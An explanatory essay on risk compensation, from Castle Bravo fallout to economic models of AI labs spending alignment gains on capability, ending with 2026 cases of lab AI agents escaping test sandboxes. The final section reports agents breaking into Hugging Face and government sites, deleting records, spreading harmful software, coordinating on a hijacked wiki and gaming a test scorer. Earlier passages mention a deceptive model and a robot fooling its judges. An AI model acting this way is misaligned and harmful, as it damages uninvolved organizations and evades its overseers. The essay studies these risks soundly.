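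Harm caused by an intervention is also different from harm caused by expecting one. In the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013), Kuperman claims that NATO's 2011 intervention made the Libyan war last about six times as long. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the rebels took up arms because they expected NATO to help.

A case meets the test for displacement if the hope of rescue causes a rebellion and reprisals follow that would not otherwise have happened. The promise to intervene makes rebellion seem less risky to the rebels, and the civilians it was supposed to protect become the third parties who bear the risk. Kosovo is a strong candidate because the rebels seem to have wanted Western intervention, though that doesn't prove they would not have rebelled without the prospect of it. Kuperman also acknowledges that interventions have saved thousands of lives and may have deterred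 other killings, so the promise could still protect more civilians than it endangers.

### Castle Bravo and the choice of a distant test site

A government can also endanger foreigners by choosing where to do hazardous work. After the Second World War, the United States administered the Marshall Islands, Pacific atolls thousands of miles from its mainland, and tested many of its largest nuclear weapons there.

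On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up much of the lithium in the fuel, would add little to the explosion.

Radioactive ash fell on Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles to the east. Many people there soon suffered burns, vomiting and hair loss. American forces evacuated 28 of their own servicemen from a neighboring atoll on March 2, but did not evacuate the 64 people on Rongelap until March 3. The islanders returned in 1957, after American officials told them it was safe, and many later developed thyroid tumors. They left again in 1985 because they feared the atoll was still contaminated.

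The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

The United States paid Japan $2 million in 1955 without accepting legal liability. Congress approved $950,000 for the people of Rongelap in 1964. An agreement that took effect in 1986 provided a $150 million fund for the Marshall Islands and created a tribunal to judge claims. In 2007, the tribunal awarded Rongelap about $1 billion, but the fund had far too little money to pay it.

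Castle Bravo is the clearest case of displacement here. Testing far from home reduced the danger to Americans but exposed islanders who had not agreed to the test to its fallout. The choice of site harmed the islanders, because they would have been in no danger if the test had taken place in Nevada or not at all. The United States had been testing much smaller bombs in Nevada since 1951, but Americans would hardly have tolerated a 15-megaton explosion there.

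The distant site was itself the safety measure, and it moved the harm directly, as a campaign to put an incinerator in another town does. Unlike the belted driver, the United States didn't have to become bolder to put others at risk. The mistake about the yield made the fallout much worse, but even a 6-megaton explosion would have left the main danger in the Pacific.

The injuries to the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew caused an outcry in Japan and added to international pressure to stop nuclear tests. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground, where the earth normally traps most of the radioactive material. France did not sign the treaty, and from 1966 to 1974 it carried out atmospheric tests over French Polynesia, nearly 10,000 miles from Paris.

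## How an alignment advance can become a more dangerous AI system

An AI lab that lost control of a very powerful system could suffer along with everyone else, whereas the United States could test its bombs thousands of miles from its own citizens. Better alignment is therefore like better brakes, which leave outsiders worse off only if drivers respond by adding more risk than the brakes remove. In 2024, the economist Philip Trammell used a simple model to show that an AI lab might respond that strongly.

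### How far a lab decides to go

In Trammell's model, people outside the lab do an amount of safety work, S, and the lab then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The system either causes a catastrophe that wipes everyone out or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival is:

P = e^(−C/S)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Survival is certain if the lab adds no risky capability (C = 0). Otherwise, more capability lowers the chance of survival and more safety work (S) raises it. A system with a capability of 1 leaves a 61 percent chance of survival if S is 2 and a 78 percent chance if S is 4.

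The lab gets nothing if there is a catastrophe. Otherwise it gets C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the new system. The model measures capability by what it is worth to the lab, so each extra unit adds 1 to this payoff. The lab chooses C to make its expected payoff as large as possible:

P(C + k) = e^(−C/S)(C + k)

Adding a little capability increases C + k by a proportion of 1/(C + k) per unit and reduces the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S per unit. The lab keeps going as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and stops when they are equal. That happens when C + k = S, so:

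C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the lab doesn't deploy anything risky.

Suppose k is 1. When S is 2, the lab chooses a capability, C, of 1. Another hundredth of a unit would increase its payoff by half a percent but also cut the chance of survival by half a percent, so it has no reason to continue. If S rises to 4, that extra hundredth cuts the chance of survival by only a quarter of a percent, and the lab continues until C is 3. The chance of survival is then e^(−3/4), or 47 percent.

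Doubling the safety work has raised the chance of catastrophe from 39 to 53 percent, because the lab also increased capability. If the lab had left capability at 1, the chance would have fallen to 22 percent. The increase in capability therefore offset about 178 percent of the reduction that the safety work would have produced.

Trammell compares safety work to an improvement in carrot farming that makes carrots cheaper. Someone who likes carrots and potatoes about equally may respond by buying more carrots and fewer potatoes. Similarly, after safety work, each added unit of capability reduces the chance of survival by less, and the lab responds by adding so much more capability that the chance of survival ends up lower than before.

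The result depends on k. If the lab thought life without the system was as bad as the catastrophe, k would be 0, and the chance of survival would be 37 percent however much safety work anyone did. This matches Wilde's thermostat, in which people offset all of their added safety by taking more risk. If k is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, the lab has something to lose and starts out cautious. With k at 1 and S at 1, it deploys nothing and everyone survives. It starts deploying because of further safety work. Similarly, if airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes.

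The size of the effect also depends on the formula for survival. If the chance of survival were 1 − C²/S, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 would lower that chance only from 85 to 81 percent. The fall from 61 to 47 percent is therefore not a forecast.

### What happens to people outside the lab

Trammell's model has no separate outsiders, but one is easy to add. Suppose this outsider values survival as much as the lab does but gains nothing from the new capability. Her expected payoff is then the chance of survival. The table keeps k at 1 and shows what happens to her and the lab as safety work increases. The last column shows her chance of survival if something prevents the lab from going beyond a capability of 1.

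| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses | Lab's expected payoff | Chance of survival | Chance of survival with capability capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.89 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 4.07 | 41% | 90% |

When safety work rises from 2 to 4, the lab's expected payoff goes up by 56 percent, while the outsider's chance of survival drops by 13 percentage points. The lab has weighed the odds correctly and would die in the catastrophe too. It accepts the extra danger because, unlike the outsider, it gets something in return.

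Most people would probably gain something from a very capable AI system, such as better medicine. If the outsider gets at least 17 percent as much as the lab from each unit of capability, the advance from 2 to 4 leaves her better off on average. But she would need to get at least 37 percent as much to prefer the resulting system to no system. So whether alignment work has shifted risk onto her depends partly on how widely the lab's customers and competitors spread the benefits.

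If capability is capped at 1, though, raising safety work from 2 to 4 increases her chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent. In the table, the capped chance of survival falls before it rises, because the first increases in safety work lead the lab to deploy a system that is still unsafe, and further increases make it safer. The cap could be a law, a shortage of computer chips, or the point at which more capability is no longer useful. Trammell thinks flying has reached such a point. A pilot gains little by flying recklessly, so making planes safer now mostly means fewer crashes per flight.

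This version of the model assumes that the catastrophe hurts the lab as much as it hurts anyone else, but many lesser harms fall mainly on other people. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. The harm to the victim never appears in the developer's accounts. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For harms like these, an alignment method can work more like a seat belt than like brakes. A method that stops a system from disobeying or embarrassing the company that runs it makes the system safer for that company to sell, but may do nothing to protect the people whom customers use the system against.

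A lab can also overestimate how effective its safety work is. Suppose S is 2, but the lab believes the work is twice as effective as it is. It then chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival falls to 22 percent. Even the lab has a lower expected payoff (0.89) than if it had deployed nothing.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways alignment work could create this kind of false security. Training can make a system look aligned when it isn't. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A method can also work on current systems but fail on more capable ones, and a company can do showy safety work mainly to improve its reputation.

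In practice, the lab may take years to build a system with a capability of 3, and until then outsiders have the 78 percent chance of survival that the safety work gave them. The delay matters if people can use it to find better safeguards or pass a law. It also makes the problem easy to miss, because someone who publishes a new alignment method won't see labs change their plans the following month.

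### Whether labs are holding back

The main objection to applying Trammell's model to AI is that labs may not be holding back. If a lab is already building the most capable system it can, better alignment can't lead it to build a more capable one. Some early critics thought this was roughly the situation in 2024 and might never change. If so, safety work would simply make everyone safer.

Trammell largely agreed about 2024. He didn't claim to know how large the effect was for AI, but he expected it to grow. Once a lab can build a system that offers enormous benefits but also carries a large risk of disaster, fear of the disaster may lead the lab to build something much less capable than it could. Safety work that reduced the risk could then lead to a large increase in capability.

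Trammell's critics also argued that much safety research helps people learn how dangerous AI systems are without making any system safer. Such research could be especially useful when labs are holding back, because the lab that sees the least danger is the most likely to press ahead, and it has less reason to do so if it shares the others' view of the risk. Trammell accepted that this kind of research would not encourage labs to take more risk in the way his model describes.

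Labs did sometimes hold back training in 2026. After AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

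In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

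These decisions weaken the objection considerably. A lab that will resume training once it has better safeguards is holding back because of danger. A reliable way to keep AI agents within their authorized scope would presumably make OpenAI more willing to release GPT-6.1 Astra or a similar model.

Outsiders wouldn't necessarily be worse off. They would face a more capable system, but one without the fault that stopped its release. They would lose only if its remaining dangers were greater than those of the system they would otherwise have faced. The summer pauses were also short, so they aren't evidence that fear of disaster keeps labs' systems far less capable than they could be. Trammell expects the strongest response when it does.

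Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This makes Trammell's effect less likely at Anthropic, but only because a lab that will go ahead with or without adequate safeguards doesn't need an alignment advance to persuade it. Outsiders would get the full benefit of any advance, but they would also have lost the protection of the pause.

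### Spending better safeguards on capability

A lab can follow its safety framework perfectly and still use better safeguards to deploy a more capable system instead of reducing risk. Suppose its policy allows it to deploy a system only if the chance of catastrophe is at most 5 percent. In Trammell's formula, this limit permits a capability of about 0.10 when S, the amount of safety work, is 2, and about 0.21 when S is 4. The lab wants much more capability than this in both cases, so it deploys the most capable system the policy allows. Doubling the safety work therefore roughly doubles the capability, and the risk to outsiders stays at 5 percent.

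The limit protects outsiders very well, since without it they would face a risk of 39 or 53 percent. But once it is in place, further alignment work does not lower their risk, because the added risk from a more capable system exactly offsets the safety gain. Outsiders gain only a share of that system's benefits.

Outsiders can also end up worse off. If an accident with the more capable system would hurt more people, the same 5 percent chance of an accident means more expected harm. If the policy applies to each system separately and the risks are independent, a lab that deploys ten systems can follow the policy and still expose outsiders to about a 40 percent chance of at least one accident.

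Real safety frameworks usually tie safeguards to levels of capability instead of setting one numerical limit, but the result can be similar. Once a lab develops the safeguards its policy requires for the next level, the policy no longer prevents it from deploying a system at that level. The safeguards may leave outsiders safer than before, but the policy doesn't guarantee this.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes an early use of a fixed risk limit. In 1942, Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not proceed if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy," because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had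 chosen the right model.

An AI lab that estimates the risk of its own system has the same problem and also has money at stake. If its estimate is just above the limit, it has a strong reason to look for evidence that the safeguards work better than it thought, and much less reason to look for evidence that they work worse.

A rule that fixes the speed of development, instead of the level of risk, would leave outsiders with more of the gain. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power between research on new capabilities, safety research and customers. At "full speed," these get 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the lab goes from automating most coding to outperforming top human experts in 18 months. Gan then increases the share for safety research by taking computing power from customers, so the system becomes more capable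 on the same schedule.

The best version of this plan that Gan tested cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent. These results depend on the starting figures, which are assumptions. Risk compensation can't cancel the gain under this plan because the extra safety work doesn't bring more capable systems any sooner. In exchange, customers give up services worth about two months of what they would have received on average during the 18-month period.

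The schedule might not stay fixed, because safety research can also make systems more capable. Guest and colleagues make a similar point about alignment in general. A system that does what its developer intends is more useful as well as safer, so an alignment advance can increase both the reward for deploying a system and the lab's willingness to deploy it.

Gan also mentions a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a ceiling on risk per month. This could work better than a limit for each system, because deploying more systems wouldn't increase the risk allowed each month. But the total risk would still depend on how long the dangerous period lasted. At 1 percent a month, it would reach about 17 percent over 18 months.

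### The search for a release that alignment changed

The best direct evidence would be a system that a lab had decided not to release, then released because of a new alignment method. Very little evidence of this kind is public.

Trammell's own example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers like those rated highly. He suggests that RLHF may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. This is plausible, but he doesn't identify a release that depended on RLHF.

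The history of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gives this argument some support. Guest and colleagues describe an early version that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as an activist who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI then trained the model to be less harmful before releasing it. OpenAI probably would not have sold the early version to the public, and Guest and colleagues say nobody has suggested it planned to. But this doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if RLHF had never existed. It might have used cruder filters, released a less capable model, or waited.

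Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also released in 2023 and known as Sydney, is evidence against this effect. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have made it less blatantly misaligned with existing methods, particularly RLHF, but the company released it without doing so. Since poor alignment evidently didn't keep Microsoft from releasing the chatbot, the release can't have depended on better alignment.

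Since 2025, some researchers have become much more confident about alignment. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argued in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable." His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's also improved. Another article from inside the company, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, still describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned."

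Leike also mentions that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, and that Anthropic lowered most of those rates before releasing the model in May 2025. This comes closest to the evidence we would want, but Leike doesn't say whether Anthropic would have delayed or canceled the model if the deception had remained. He also warns that researchers are still working on "easy mode" because they can read and understand what current systems do, which may not be true of systems much more capable than people.

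Greater confidence has already changed what some people do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

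Garriga-Alonso's decision is an example of what economists call crowding out, in which some safety work leads people to do less of it. Trammell distinguishes this from risk compensation because the lab's choice of capability need not change. Crowding out could still leave outsiders less protected if many researchers left safety work and current methods later failed. But neither man decides which models a lab releases, and the fact that researchers now see less danger doesn't show that labs are taking more risks.

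GPT-6.1 Astra could eventually provide better evidence. If OpenAI fixes the problem that held it back, releases it, and publishes the test results from before and after the fix, outsiders will be able to see that a safeguard changed a decision. To tell whether they are safer as a result, they would also need to know what OpenAI would have released instead.

### The dangerous valley

An alignment advance can hurt outsiders even if a lab responds less strongly than in Trammell's model. It is enough for the lab to deploy one system it had been holding back. Suppose the system would earn its developer 100 and give everyone else benefits worth 100, but a catastrophe would cause losses of 400 for the developer and 2,000 for everyone else. Deploying it benefits the developer on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 25 percent, but benefits everyone else only if the chance is below 5 percent.

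If the chance is 40 percent, the developer doesn't deploy the system and nobody is hurt. An alignment advance that reduces it to 15 percent makes deployment worth 40 to the developer but leaves everyone else 200 worse off on average. If a further advance reduces it to 2 percent, everyone gains. Guest and colleagues call the range in between a "dangerous valley," where a system is safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it but too dangerous for deployment to benefit society.

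Very capable systems could cause harm even before release, so the valley can also affect the decision to start or continue training. Guest and colleagues still think alignment work is extremely valuable and that governments should support it. Their argument is a reason to continue alignment research all the way across the valley, and to control deployment until then.

### What rivals do to the gain

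Competition can widen the valley, because a lab that waits may lose the prize to someone else. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying AI competition, created an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues. In this model, companies can accept a higher risk of disaster in exchange for better performance, which helps them beat their rivals. Suppose an alignment breakthrough makes every system safer at its current level of performance. Each company can then push performance further without taking more risk than before, and fears that the others will. If they all do, the breakthrough may not make anyone safer.

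The exception is when companies have already reached a level where more performance is prohibitively expensive. They can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so the breakthrough reduces the risk. Alignment research may therefore be most useful when companies care least about safety, because those companies are already pushing performance as far as they can. If companies are somewhat cautious, a small advance may do little for outsiders, but a large one can bring the companies to that limit and make everyone safer.

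Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is highly unlikely to increase total risk in practice. In its model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the race has a particular mathematical form. Trammell's formula also assumes that safety work is effective at every level of performance, since doubling S lets the lab double its capability at no extra risk, however capable the system already is.

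Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether alignment methods will keep working as systems become more capable. If a method works only on moderately capable systems and labs know this, it makes those systems safer without making it more attractive to build dangerous ones. If labs don't know, they may rely on it for more capable systems, where it fails.

Competition matters even more in Polborn's model. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning but may cross an unknown threshold that triggers a catastrophe for everyone. Only the most reckless player's choice affects the danger, so a player who is more careful than its rivals lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, when no player can gain by changing its own choice, all players choose the same level of restriction, and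 the player who most wants to win determines which levels are possible.

Polborn doesn't use the model to study an alignment advance, but its equations imply what could happen if one let every system become twice as powerful before reaching the catastrophic threshold. The players weigh how much a given percentage increase in power adds to their chances of winning against how much it adds to the risk. After the advance, both effects are the same at twice the old level of power as they previously were at the old level. The players can therefore settle at twice the old level, with the same chance of catastrophe as before. Outsiders get no safety from the advance unless the players run into some other limit before doubling their power.

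As long as Polborn's players value winning much less than they fear the catastrophe, adding rivals makes them more careful, so a race between two is the worst case. Suppose each player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. Becoming 1 percent stronger adds about 0.25 percentage points to a player's chance of winning against one equal rival, but only about 0.09 against nine.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the industry's resources, a larger share goes into speed, and the danger is greater when one of them succeeds.

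The models differ partly because safety has no direct cost in Polborn's earlier model, while in this one, which Polborn also worked on, every dollar spent on safety slows the firm down. So nobody can say whether fewer labs would be safer for outsiders without knowing which kind of race the labs are in.

In the Chicago model, if there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

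As an example with invented numbers, suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 20 by winning the race. If its rival races alone, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, so the firm loses 30 on average by staying out. If it joins, the chance rises to 35 percent, but it has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its average loss falls to 28.5, so it joins. Both firms would be better off if neither raced. People who can't win anything face a 35 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30.

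In this model, a credible promise to go slowly could help, because rivals would feel less pressure and slow down too. Anthropic's decision to weaken its pause pledge is therefore more worrying than if it affected only Anthropic. But a promise works this way only if competitors believe it and respond, and the model isn't evidence that OpenAI or Google ever slowed down because of Anthropic's pledge.

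The race can also depend on how dangerous the firms think it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of disaster. The race can go on forever if the risk is low, but a high risk rules it out. If that is right, an alignment advance could restart a race that the firms had stopped out of fear, although each step would be less risky than before.

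In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find that giving cheaper compute to a lab usually reduces the total risk if the lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its competitors do. But helping a lab that is only slightly more cautious than its competitors often increases the risk. A lab's sincere concern about alignment is therefore not enough to show that helping it get ahead would protect outsiders.

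Some people expect competition to improve alignment instead. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given labs strong reasons to build better alignment tools, and cites the same 2025 improvement that encouraged Leike. The argument has some merit, because customers do want models that follow instructions and don't lie to them.

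Customers pay for protection from the harms they notice themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, which build products with it. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The model's provider may invest too little, because others get part of the benefit without paying for it. Competition could therefore produce polished, obedient products while leaving the underlying model less safe than it should be.

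### An experiment with a race

These models assume that companies calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a new technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and immediately paid more.

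A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each additional round, so the average was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and players who tied split it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

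If players compensated strongly for lower risk, those with a maximum of 60 percent should have chosen Unsafe more often than those with a maximum of 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference before running the experiment, but found none. Players who liked risk in a separate test did not choose Unsafe significantly more often either. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, seemed somewhat more willing to choose Unsafe, but the difference was not statistically significant after the first round.

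The rules may explain part of this. One Unsafe choice in a nine-round race is enough to beat an opponent who always plays Safe. That choice carries a setback risk of 10 percent when the maximum risk is 90 percent, and about 7 percent when the maximum is 60 percent. Both risks are small compared with the chance to win the whole prize, so players in both groups had good reason to take at least some risk. A race that one reckless step can decide is a poor test of sensitivity to risk, though real labs might face such a race.

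The opponent's behavior mattered more. Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 players and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. When the players were level and a player had chosen Safe in the previous round, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the player's odds of switching to Unsafe by about 1.8 to 1.9. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this result was less reliable and depended on what else the analysis included.

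The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and they caution that the results don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's. Still, the pattern suggests that an alignment advance at one lab could affect outsiders through its competitors. If the lab uses the advance to move faster, a rival without it may cut corners to keep up, and the rival's system will be no safer than before.

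The experiment can't show how willing people are to gamble with someone else's safety, because only the player who took the risk could suffer a setback. A version in which each setback also cost an uninvolved person money would much more closely resemble the situation of people outside the labs.

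## Outsiders harmed by AI labs' own tests in 2026

Outsiders suffered part of the damage when AI labs' tests went wrong in 2026, unlike in the racing experiment. Many of these tests measured how well AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack into computers. The labs usually ran them in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to have no open internet connection. Some agents reached the internet anyway and got into systems whose owners didn't know about the tests.

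### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private code and data while looking for answers to a hacking test.

Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI says in its August technical report that it connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, told Hugging Face that day, and told the public on July 21.

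Safeguards on other companies' AI models made Hugging Face's investigation of the attack harder. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that these safeguards could not distinguish between attackers and people responding to an attack, so Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own hardware instead. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running with many of their safeguards switched off.

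*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside investigation for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and some had worked for days on tricking the program that scored the test. This supports OpenAI's account that the agents were trying to do well on the test. But the investigators did not study why OpenAI's staff had trusted the sandbox.

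### Australian government websites

On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into non-public statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, through a portal run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month.

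OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records or other sensitive data. If so, the main harms were the intrusion itself, the cost of investigating it, and the weeks when the agency couldn't fix a weakness it didn't know about.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

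OpenAI reported a later discovery much faster. On September 29, it found that its agents had accessed non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June. It told the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which counts this as the sixth Australian government site involved. The company could evidently have told Services Australia sooner, although it took about three months to find the New South Wales breach.

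### Organizations that hadn't noticed

Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found that Claude models had broken into three organizations since April. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

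Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic didn't name the organizations or their countries, so the public can't tell how many were abroad.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

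All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company, Irregular. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Irregular made the same kind of mistake in a test for OpenAI. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model then attacked, according to an OpenAI post quoted by Willison (2026). Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* that a Google Gemini model also got out of a test environment and into real systems at three companies.

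| Whose systems | Country | When agents got in | When the lab told them | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | United States | July 11–13 | July 20 | 7–9 days |
| Services Australia | Australia | June 18 | September 10 | 12 weeks |
| New South Wales government | Australia | June | Around October 1 | At least 3 months |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | Not named | From April | From July 27 | About 3 months for the earliest |
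| Outsiders in Anthropic's fourth incident | Not named | January | August or later | At least 6 months |

Some victims were much smaller than Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI acknowledged this on September 5, after a news report revealed it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes other affected sites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry pages and the personal websites of Polish technology workers. A teacher is much less likely than Hugging Face to have security staff who would notice this kind of activity.

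### Who paid for the damage

PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) says that in a case like this, the company that was hacked pays for the cleanup. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines. It later joined an OpenAI program that gives trusted organizations access to AI for cyber defense. That access may be useful, but it isn't payment for the damage. Anthropic said it was working with the organizations it had reached to repair the harm, but didn't say who would pay. In Australia, taxpayers are funding a task force on the breaches and a review of government computer security.

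By mid-November, no lab was publicly known to have compensated the people its agents had harmed. California had just sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but no court had ruled on the case.

The incidents were still expensive for OpenAI. Training pauses followed, and the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. These expenses give OpenAI a reason to prevent another breach, even though none of the money goes to the victims.

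### Whether trust in the sandbox made labs bolder

These incidents would be cases of risk compensation if the labs took more risk because they thought the sandbox made it safe. Both labs did remove precautions inside the sandbox. OpenAI ran its agents without the classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests in its products. Anthropic did much the same, and says that testing a model this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

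Neither lab would likely tell such a model to hack its way to an answer on the open internet, so the sandbox probably made them willing to run tests they would otherwise have avoided or changed. California makes a harsher version of this argument in its lawsuit, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

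However, the labs had another reason to switch off the classifiers. A classifier that blocks hacking would also block a hacking test, so the labs would learn little about what their models could do. Trust in the sandbox may have made switching them off acceptable without being the reason for it.

Monitoring is a better place to look for the effect of that trust, because a monitor that stops an agent only when it leaves the sandbox needn't interfere with the test. Anthropic built one after the incidents and then resumed testing. Before building it, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests were over. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment.

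The lab appears to have omitted a precaution because it trusted the sandbox, but the omission may have been an oversight. Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to improve its security in April, and about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work, which suggests the company was still worried about security. But the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

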